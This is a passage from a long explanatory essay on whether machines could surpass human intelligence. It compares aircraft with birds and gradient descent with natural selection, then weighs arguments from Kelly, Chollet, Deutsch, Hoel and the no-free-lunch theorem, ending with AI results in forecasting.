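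The first half of this argument is convincing, because the brain would look intricate whether or not a simpler design could match it. The graph is much weaker evidence because it contains only one invention. Knowledge of wings and steering improved in the same decades as engines, so we can't tell from one case which of them had delayed flight. Kokotajlo himself calls the case weak evidence and wants someone to check whether flight was typical.

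### Problems with the comparison

Nobody has systematically checked where engineering has beaten evolved designs. People cite flight because aircraft work so well, and they rarely mention what engineers have not built, such as a machine that eats grass and gives birth to another machine. Even within flight, AI Impacts picked its examples informally and says it no longer knows why it included some of the planes. A fair test would list the problems and the measures before anyone looked at the results.

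Whether an animal or a machine performs better can depend on the measure. A monarch butterfly travels at least 47 million times as far as a 747 per unit of energy, mainly because it weighs about half a gram. Relative to body length, a pigeon is also faster than the SR-71 Blackbird, at 75 lengths per second to about 30.

Forecasters have already used numbers from such comparisons. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* report for Open Philanthropy used them as one reason to think that an AI system would need to be somewhat larger than the brain to match it. The report's headline date for human-level AI, around the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible" according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). The forecast had many parts, and the mistake may lie in another one, but the implausible date is still a reason to be careful with figures based on comparing machines with birds and kidneys.

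A deeper problem with the comparison to flight is that intelligence, unlike speed or lift, is not a single quantity with units. Aircraft engineers knew what they were trying to increase and could measure it after every flight. With intelligence, engineers can do this only for one task at a time, so the comparison supports predictions that machines will surpass us at particular, measurable tasks better than predictions about intelligence in general.

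Flying well is not a single quantity either, and aircraft transformed travel without being able to land on a twig. Machines may likewise matter without matching evolved designs at everything. But a superintelligence, as defined at the start, would have to be far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, and after more than 120 years no aircraft is better than a bird at nearly everything a bird does in the air. That may be only because nobody has wanted to pay for one. By contrast, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and several of them say they are trying to build general ability.

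## Natural selection and machine training compared as ways of searching

AI companies choose the overall structure of a neural network and a way to score it, then run an automatic procedure that searches for settings with a good score. They do not design general ability part by part, as aircraft makers design a wing. Natural selection also finds designs without a designer, so it resembles machine training more closely than birds resemble aircraft.

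### How gradient descent works

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, and training adjusts them. The usual method, *gradient descent*, repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on some examples and measure its error.
2. Calculate, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply.
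3. Move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.
4. Start again with new examples.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and predicts *a* + 2*b* for a case where the right answer is 10. It starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so it predicts 5 and its squared error is 25. At that point, the squared error falls at a rate of 10 per unit added to *a* and 20 per unit added to *b*. If we increase each weight by a twentieth of its rate, *a* becomes 1.5 and *b* becomes 3. The prediction rises to 7.5 and the squared error drops to 6.25.

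Large networks have hundreds of billions of weights. *Backpropagation*, the usual way to do the second step, works backwards from the error to find the slope for every weight. This takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

Mutations occur without regard to whether they help, and a change is tested only when some animal carries it. In a network with *n* weights, a small random step typically changes the error by only about 1/√*n* as much as a step of the same length in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and half of random steps increase the error. With a billion weights, the ratio is about 1 to 30,000.

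| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes, through mutation and sexual mixing | The weights of a network |
| What is scored | Number of descendants | Error on training examples |
| What a step reveals | Which existing variants did better | A slope for every weight |
| Length of a step | About 25 years in humans | Seconds |

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in roughly a million steps of a few seconds each, according to details it published in 2024. A million human generations would take 25 million years.

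### How much selection can learn in a generation

Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a useful variant. Each generation, the population doubles and then half of it dies. If only animals without the variant die, the share of carriers doubles each generation, and after ten generations every animal is a carrier. Identifying one possibility in 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits, so selection has added one bit of information per generation.

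J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant does not depend on how strong selection is. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains that Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number exactly equals the information gained. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit for species that reproduce sexually. If each pair has *N* offspring, selection can add at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. He expects real rates to be much lower. In his example, a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages, each of which raises fitness by 2 per cent and takes about 130 generations to spread. The rate is therefore only 0.03 bits per generation.

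David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, sex lets a population gain about √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits. One death can remove many unfavourable variants at once, and mixing genes brings together good variants from different survivors. But the model assumes that the effects of variants are additive. Worden calls this absurd, because a protein or a brain circuit can fail completely if one part is wrong.

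Each model probably suits a different kind of change. The genetic studies of test scores found thousands of variants whose effects roughly add up within the normal human range, and selection can act on many of them at the same time. Worden's ten stages take 1,300 generations only because each stage can start only after the previous one is finished. His model is a closer fit for a new circuit whose parts are useless separately.

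Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). For a sexual population in which selection acts on both parents, the limit is twice the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies. With 10,000 individuals and a variation of 0.01 bits, it is 200 bits per generation. The actual rate may be lower, and the limit includes information about the mix of genotypes as well as about any one genome. Selection uses fitness differences most efficiently when it acts weakly on many positions, as it appears to do for test scores.

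The information that selection has put into a genome is hard to measure. A simple method counts the positions where a change would lower fitness and allows two bits for each. At least 7 per cent of the human genome qualifies, which gives 49 megabytes, or about 80 books. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows that this method can greatly overestimate the information. On a fully random fitness landscape, a genome of five million positions reaches a local peak after only about 17 improvements. Every position then counts as selected, because any change would lower fitness, yet nearly all of the sequence is still as random as when it started. A species at a local optimum may therefore have gained very little from its search.

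Worden estimates that animal brains have evolved for about 100 million generations. If selection added a tenth of a bit of brain design per generation, the total would be 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The 80,000 generations in which hominin brains tripled in size would have added about 8,000 bits. Even at a hundred times that rate, they would have added less than a tenth of a megabyte. This fits the finding that a human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, and it suggests that evolution probably did not try many different designs for human intelligence.

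John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, so at that rate it could store about 1.5 trillion bits, or more than a million per training step.

### Growing a learner and training one

The figures of 10 million bits and 1.5 trillion bits measure different things. A genome contains instructions for growing a brain, which then learns from experience. A network's weights contain what the network has learned, including many facts and rules that people don't inherit, such as the date of a battle or the grammar of French.

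Gradient descent is therefore closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) argues that evolution's counterpart is mainly the research community. Researchers try network designs and training methods, and those that work well persist in later papers and software. Researchers have no gradient to follow, and each trial can take months, but they can plan several changes together, borrow a method from an unrelated field, or abandon a design and start again.

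Hannun thought in 2021 that the field was neglecting automated evolution. Human intelligence took about a billion times as long to evolve as a child takes to learn, and he argued that some of that evolutionary search would be worth reproducing. Even though evolution is wasteful, he expected better results from letting computers evolve the designs that people were choosing by hand. He acknowledged that evolutionary methods had so far done little to improve the best systems. Since then, most progress has come from gradient descent on larger networks that people designed.

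*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats evolution, individual learning, shared culture and science as successive ways of learning, with faster and more frequent feedback at each stage. A language model trains on human writing, which contains much of what culture and science have produced. Its short training time therefore doesn't include the centuries people spent producing that material.

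### If blind evolution could do it

Several writers have used evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared human-level AI with flight, which birds had shown was possible before anyone built an aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, we probably can too.

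Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this reasoning. As Yudkowsky also noted, only planets where intelligence evolved have inhabitants who can observe that it did. Even if it evolves on just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet will find that evolution produced them. Our existence therefore doesn't show that evolution can produce intelligence reliably, and evolution may have needed luck that no engineer could count on.

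How serious this gap is depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten or a thousand people exist, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone in the small group would be in those rooms, compared with one in a hundred in the large group, so the small group is a hundred times more likely than the large one. On the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for the larger group. This exactly cancels the first effect, so the two groups are equally likely.

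Self-indication strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would outweigh even evidence favouring the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. It also makes us certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like us, provided we gave that any chance to begin with. Because self-indication nearly settles a question about biology before we examine any biological evidence, it gives the evolutionary argument weak support.

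Self-sampling doesn't settle how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that observers would not automatically find. We were bound to find that intelligence had evolved in our own ancestors, but not that it had also evolved in octopuses. Our last common ancestor with them was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are further examples. This is evidence that evolving fairly clever animals from the first ones with nervous systems was not extremely difficult. It is weaker evidence about the step from a clever animal to a human, which we have seen only once, or about the origin of neurons, which all these animals inherited.

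### The dispute over hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our evolution depended on at least one *hard step*, an improbable change that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Human intelligence took over four billion years to appear, and Earth may remain habitable for only about another billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet has, it will evolve on only a few planets and will tend to appear late, as it did here.

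The same reasoning limits how many such steps there could have been. In the simplest model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If about four-fifths of Earth's habitable time had passed when we appeared, intelligence would appear as early as it did here on only 0.8ⁿ of successful planets. That fraction is 21 per cent for seven steps, but about one in five billion for a hundred. Luck could therefore have helped with a few steps but not with hundreds. Under the model, it is also very likely that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

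*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the evolution of intelligence may have involved no hard, or highly improbable, steps. The candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each looks improbable because it seems to have happened only once. But early rivals may have died out without leaving fossils, or the first success may have taken the available habitats and prevented a second. For example, one group of amoebas took in photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Only three species with this ability are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had happened twice.

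On this account, humans appeared late because Earth's surface had to change first, especially through the build-up of oxygen. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any single step might have had to wait for the environment to change. He objects that the candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps close to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce that pattern, whereas on the environmental account it looks like a coincidence. He also thinks an improbable step somewhere is needed to explain the absence of visible alien civilisations. The even spacing is only modest evidence, because there are just five candidates and researchers chose them after the fact.

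Much of this dispute doesn't matter for machines. Four of the five candidates came before human-like brains, and engineers don't have to reinvent photosynthesis or the complex cell. Only the last is directly relevant to building a mind. Even if evolution reached human intelligence easily, that would show at most that engineers can reach the human level. It would give no reason to think they can pass it, since evolution has produced no example of anything more intelligent than humans.

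### What it would cost to run evolution again

Some writers wanted to use evolution more literally, by simulating it on a computer. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing this would require. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They raised this to 10²⁵ to cover other animals and assumed a billion years of evolution. To simulate all of this in a year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron needs to be. Their stated inputs seem to give a low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ a second.

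Over a whole year, the range published in 2012 comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used about 10⁴¹. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The low end of the 2012 range is about 600 billion times that. Later models may have used more computing than Grok 4, but companies rarely publish the figure.

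These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They were meant as rough upper limits, and Shulman and Bostrom listed many ways an engineer could do better. Natural selection keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and much of it acts on the competition between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. AI developers avoided most of the question by training networks directly, without simulating a billion years of evolution. The amount of computing needed to rerun evolution is therefore almost useless for estimating how much today's methods need.

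### Does machine training get stuck too?

Like a species, a network could in principle stop at a poor local optimum, which for a network is a set of weights where every small change raises the error. Many researchers in the 1990s worried about this and preferred methods guaranteed to find the best solution.

In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that large networks mostly meet saddle points rather than local minima. Saddle points slow training down, but some direction still reduces the error. As with genotypes of many positions, a point is a trap only if no direction offers an improvement. If each direction independently had a one-in-two chance of offering none, the chance that 20 directions would all offer none would be about one in a million. The directions are not really independent, and the points that do trap a network tend to have low error already. In 2018 two teams, one led by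 Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, found that they could join separately trained networks by paths along which the error stayed low, similar to the ridges that Gavrilets proposed for genotypes.

However, in the same year Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir showed that bad local optima are common in some small networks, though adding a few more neurons makes them much rarer. More importantly, a network can reach a very low error and still be a poor design for reasoning. Gradient descent searches only over the weights of a given network, so it can't find a better kind of network.

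Researchers could therefore be stuck even when their networks are not. Sara Hooker called one form of this the *hardware lottery* in a 2020 essay. Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, so methods that rely on this get more use, and chip makers then design the next chips for them. A better method that runs badly on those chips may look worse in every early test. Hannun similarly worries that fashion in research favours refining existing models over trying different ones. Shulman and Bostrom also thought engineers might run into dead ends, but expected them to escape more easily than evolution does. A laboratory can pay for years of work on a method that does not yet perform well, whereas natural selection removes unfit forms even if they could have led to better ones.

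Human data might also hold machines back because a language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and this objective rewards matching human writing, not surpassing it. Prediction can still require more than the writer could do unaided. For example, a medical report may list a patient's symptoms and then a diagnosis that doctors reached only after surgery. To predict the diagnosis from the symptoms alone, a model would have to do better than the doctors did. But Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers increasingly add training in which a model attempts problems and a program checks the answers, so the score doesn't depend on imitating people. This works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

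Some recent systems combine evolutionary search with models trained by gradient descent. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs. A language model proposes changes to the better ones, an automatic test scores the results, and the best become the starting points for the next round. The model has learned from a great deal of code, so its changes are far from random, and it can alter many lines at once. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. According to Google DeepMind, it also matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

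Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, released later in 2025, was designed to reach similar results with far fewer trials. In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues went further with TTT-Discover, which keeps training the language model while it works on a single problem. All these systems can make changes that a series of single mutations might never produce. But they all need a reliable automatic score, and nobody has one for intelligence in general.

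### Copies that share what they learn

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that digital machines have an advantage over brains because different machines can run exactly the same model. If one machine breaks, the model survives on another. This requires a lot of energy and precisely made parts. A brain's connections suit only that brain's own cells, so what a person knows dies with them unless they have taught it to someone.

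Digital copies of a model can also learn in parallel. Thousands of copies can start with the same weights, train on different data and average the changes to their weights, so each learns from all the data. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He concludes that large-scale digital computing is probably far better than biological computing at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

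People also pool knowledge, but slowly. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister measured, a student who listened for eight hours every day would take in about 100 million bits a year. One exchange of 16-bit changes to all 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 carries about 6.5 trillion bits, which the student would need roughly 60,000 years to take in. Much of that exchange is repetitive, and a good explanation may be worth more, bit for bit, than weight changes. The machines' true advantage is therefore smaller, but it is still hard to see how brains could come close.

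Shared learning among copies of a model isn't enough to support Hinton's conclusion about intelligence. The copies will each contain more knowledge, but that doesn't show greater intelligence, since a library also contains far more than any reader knows. If all the copies train on human writing, averaging the changes to their weights doesn't supply ideas that nobody has written down. For that, they would need new experience from experiments or from problems with checkable answers.

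Machines also have much lower *sample efficiency* than humans, meaning they need more experience to reach a given skill. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 trained on over 100,000 times as many. Part of the gap may come from what evolution built into the child's brain, and part from sight, touch and conversation, which the word count leaves out. The brain may also have a better way of learning than backpropagation. If it does, today's machines succeed partly by using more data to make up for a worse method, and a builder who discovered the brain's method could combine it with exact copying.

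## Whether there is anything to gain above human intelligence

Copying and faster search would let machines surpass human intelligence only if better minds than ours are possible. Some critics doubt that they are, and others doubt that "more intelligent than a human" means anything definite.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls superhuman AI a myth. He objects to pictures that draw intelligence as a line from small animals through ordinary people to geniuses, with machines beyond them. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus in order along such a line. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet it is far behind us in most other ways. Kelly regards every mind as a mixture of abilities with separate scales, so he thinks "smarter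 than humans" is meaningless. He expects machines to beat people at many things, but he doesn't expect any single machine to beat them at everything they do.

Arguments that rely on distances along a single scale of intelligence face a good objection, which is that nobody has a rule for choosing which tasks to count. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes one such argument, by Yudkowsky. If the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny, a machine that reaches the average person should pass Einstein soon afterwards. The essay lists several measures that would support these gap sizes, including neuron counts and performance on various tasks, but a scale based on memory for acorns would rank squirrels highest.

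The claim that machines could surpass us doesn't require intelligence to fall on a single scale. Suppose a person scores 60 for planning, 70 for language and 20 for arithmetic. Whether a machine that scores 40, 50 and 100 is more intelligent than the person depends on how much weight we give arithmetic. But a machine that scores 90, 95 and 100 is more intelligent however we weight the three, and a superintelligence would be like this second machine.

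Legg and Hutter's measure, mentioned at the start, supplies the weights. Its formula is

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V,

where the sum runs over every environment that a program could generate, V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

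These weights are less neutral than they look, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of language can give any agent that a program could describe a score close to the top. They also showed that an agent that does better than another in one of these environments must do worse in at least one other, because for any agent we can imagine an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else.

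Kelly is therefore right that every measure of intelligence involves choices. But people who hope for or fear superintelligence mostly care about a limited range of tasks, such as designing drugs, running companies and winning wars. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, suggests counting only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world. A machine that greatly exceeded us in those skills would matter just as much if we called it "different" instead of "smarter".

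Whether one machine could have all those skills is an empirical question. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between a superintelligence and a "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some tasks and far below us at others. Korteling and colleagues argue that combinations of such narrow systems could handle many complex problems. A program that passes each question to the right specialist system would seem to its user like one system with many skills.

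### The no-free-lunch theorem

Kelly also thinks that a mind built to do everything must do each thing worse than a specialist. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel connected this idea to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

A small example illustrates their result. Each of three closed boxes either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Ann opens box 1 and, if it is empty, box 2. Ben opens box 1 and, if it is empty, box 3.

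| Arrangements | Ann finds a prize in | Ben finds a prize in |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes 1 and 2 differ (4) | 4 | 3 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 match (4) | 2 | 3 |
| All 8 | 6 | 6 |

Ann does better than Ben if boxes 1 and 2 always differ, and worse if they always match. Averaged over all eight arrangements, they do equally well, as would anyone else who opened up to two boxes. Wolpert and Macready proved that, for any finite number of places and possible contents, all search methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For each problem in which something already seen is a useful clue, there is another in which the same clue is misleading.

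The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert is a professor, explains that one method can still be slightly better than another in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest. Two methods can therefore have the same average performance across all circumstances even though one is usually better.

More importantly, the average gives a world without any pattern as much weight as an orderly one, and nearly all possible worlds have no pattern. For example, most of the ways to assign a yes or no to each of a million cases have no description much shorter than the full list of answers. Only about one in 2^999,000 could fit into a description of 1,000 bits. In a typical world of this kind, experience of some cases doesn't help predict the next, just as the fitness of one genotype on a fully random landscape doesn't help predict the fitness of its neighbours.

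Across all these worlds, a person would do no better than a mouse, and neither would do better than guessing. If the theorem ruled out superhuman intelligence, it would also rule out people being more capable than mice. People do better than mice because the real world has regularities and human brains can use more of them. A machine could do better than people in the same way, and it wouldn't matter if it did worse in worlds that don't exist.

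Hoel recognised that the theorem averages over possibilities regardless of how likely they are, so he relied on a looser principle. He argued that adapting to one environment usually makes an organism less fit for others. No animal could withstand heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks minds face the same trade-off.

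But animals have to carry all their adaptations in one body, whereas a computer can load one program for chess and another for weather. The comparison also fails for people, who now live in more environments than almost any other large animal and have displaced many specialists. The principle does give a reason to expect a general system to be somewhat less efficient than a narrow one at the narrow one's task, but not to think that the best possible general system is about as capable as a human.

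### Which trade-offs belong to brains?

In their 2011 paper *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig discussed drugs that promise better memory or concentration. Such drugs often improve performance up to a certain dose and then make it worse, and they can improve one ability while harming another. Hills and Hertwig took this as evidence that the mind balances trade-offs, so more of a useful ability is not always better.

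Some of the trade-offs come from the brain's materials and history. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* points out that smaller, more densely packed neurons would shorten the brain's connections. But human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which tiny pores in the membrane, opening by chance, would make them fire at random. In perception, active neurons suppress their neighbours, which exaggerates contrasts and makes edges easier to see. Korteling and colleagues think the same mechanism distorts judgements of quantity and probability, for which it did not evolve, and that training does little to remove such biases.

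People also have little control over how they think. Someone whose detailed memory gets in the way of inventing something new can't temporarily weaken it. A machine might switch between settings, or run two copies of itself with different settings and compare the results.

Other trade-offs affect any thinker. A doctor who looks for tumours on scans has to decide how strong the signs must be before she reports one. Suppose the strength of the signs follows a bell curve in both healthy patients and patients with tumours, but is on average one standard deviation higher in those with tumours. If she sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, she misses 31 per cent of tumours and raises a false alarm for 31 per cent of healthy patients. If she lowers it until she misses only 5 per cent of tumours, false alarms rise to 74 per cent of healthy patients. A machine that saw the same signs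 would face the same trade-off.

However, a machine that extracted more information from each scan could separate the two groups by three standard deviations, and a halfway threshold would then give rates of about 7 per cent for both misses and false alarms. The machine would still have to trade one kind of error against the other, but it would make fewer of both than the doctor. The same is true of the trade-offs between deciding quickly and deciding carefully, and between trying new methods and sticking with a proven one. These trade-offs make a perfect thinker impossible, but they don't show that humans are close to the best possible one.

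*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, the opposite of what we would expect if each ability came at the expense of the rest. This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it appears, because differences in total resources can hide them. Families with bigger houses also tend to have more expensive cars, although each family has to choose how to divide its money. For machines, though, the total matters most, because builders can improve several abilities at once by adding computing power.

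### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could one day match us, but denies that a higher kind of thinking exists. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that anyone could understand. Once a computer can run any program, it can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks human creativity crossed a similar threshold. In his view, a machine could outdo us only in speed and memory, and people could use computers to increase their own.

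The mathematics of computing supports the part of Deutsch's argument about following programs. It doesn't show that a mind able to create some explanations can create all of them, which remains his conjecture. Even if he is right, universal minds could still differ enormously in performance. Kelly noted that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory. He was criticising people who expect to run human minds on silicon, but the same point applies to Deutsch. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every operation of the B200 chip described earlier, but at one operation a second, one second of the chip's work would take 71 million years.

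A machine that reasoned exactly like a good scientist, but a thousand times faster, would get through a year of thought in under nine hours and a 40-year career in about 15 days. Nick Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* suggests that people would find it about as baffling and hard to stop as a mind that thought better. The faster machine's advantage would shrink wherever it had to wait. If a ten-year research project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments, faster thinking cannot shorten it to less than five years.

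A larger working memory may do more than speed up work. Psychologists estimate that people can keep only about four separate items in mind at once. If an explanation depends on how 20 parts affect one another, there are 190 pairs to consider. A person can write down all 190 but attend to only a few at a time, and may never notice a pattern that involves most of them. Deutsch would answer that people can build a tool to find the pattern. The dispute is then partly about words, because the tool does what no unaided person could, and we have to decide whether to say that the tool or its owner has understood the pattern.

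*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces several typical features of human thought to our limits. People learn from few examples because life is short, break problems into parts because brains have little computing power, and pass on knowledge through culture because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another. This gives a reason to think that machines would differ from us in more than speed and size, since a machine without those limits might use methods that would never suit a person.

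### Bodies, tools and culture

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains. A human brain develops its abilities through a human body and upbringing, and it solves hard problems with language, books, instruments and other people. Chollet observed that most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional, and concluded that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. On this view, a single machine with a superb brain would gain little, because inventions come from civilisation as a whole.

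Chollet is right that a lone person who started from nothing would achieve very little. But the brain also limits how much anyone can gain from culture. Families and researchers have raised chimpanzees among people, with human teachers and tools. The animals learned some signs or a few spoken words, but never anything like a child's grammar. If a chimpanzee gets so much less than a child from the same surroundings, some other mind might get more from human culture than we do.

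An AI system doesn't have to start from nothing either, since it trains on human writing, and its copies can share what they learn much faster than people can. If intelligence comes mainly from groups, a large group of machines that communicate faster than we do could more plausibly surpass us than a single brilliant machine could. Chollet's argument is stronger against a machine suddenly outgrowing civilisation by improving its own program than against machines gradually surpassing people within civilisation.

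Kelly makes a related argument that is harder to answer, against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times as clever would still need a particle collider. Likewise, nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything published and thinking about it, because the literature lacks the necessary facts. Someone has to run the experiments and wait for living cells to grow.

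Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments, up to a point. Suppose one of 12 coins is slightly heavier or lighter than the rest, and the only instrument is a balance. Someone who weighs the coins in pairs may need six weighings to find it, while the best plan always finds it in three. No plan can guarantee success in two, because each weighing has three possible outcomes, and the nine combined outcomes of two weighings are too few to distinguish 12 coins. Even a superintelligence would need three weighings to be sure of finding the coin. In most fields, we don't know how far human science is from the minimum number of experiments, so we can't say how much time better-chosen experiments would save.

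### Problems that limit every thinker

*Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* explains that any learner, however clever, needs a minimum amount of data. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, takes about 27,000 tosses. The same notes describe processes for which the only way to learn the outcome of a million steps is to go through all of them.

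Intelligence can't create the measurements that long-range forecasts of chaotic systems, such as the weather, require. Small errors in these systems grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by less than a week, and a thousand times more accurately by about 20 days.

*Universal Limits on Intelligence* makes a similar case about scheduling and planning, where probably no method can solve every problem quickly. Like the theorems about long evolutionary climbs, this limit concerns the worst cases. Practical problems often have structure that a good method can exploit. In 2006 a team led by David Applegate proved that it had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip, although there were far too many possible tours to check one by one.

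These limits rule out a machine that can predict or plan everything. But they apply equally to mice, people and machines, so they don't show that people are close to them. Experts can be well below a limit without knowing it. In some chess endings for which computers have worked out perfect play, even grandmasters regularly make mistakes. To show that people are already at a limit, one has to examine a particular task.

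### Are human forecasters near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two such tasks in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at either task.

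In an interview with the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan said that "human performance is not limited by our biology" but by our knowledge of the world. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which he and Kapoor defend the prediction, adds that forecasting requires little computation compared with chess. Skilled teams can therefore get almost all the accuracy that the available information allows, leaving *irreducible error*.

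The irreducible error in a forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. For example, the *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, which is the best anyone can do with the same information. A forecaster who says 60 per cent will do only slightly worse, averaging 0.22. But a forecaster who finds a document with decisive evidence that justifies saying 95 per cent will average about 0.05.

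Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that nothing on the African savannah selected for good Brier scores, so we have no reason to think humans reached the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with modern training, data and tools. This clarification is fair, but it weakens their prediction. If AI is one of the tools, a person who forecasts with AI can match the AI almost by definition, and the comparison no longer shows whether people are near a limit.

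AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

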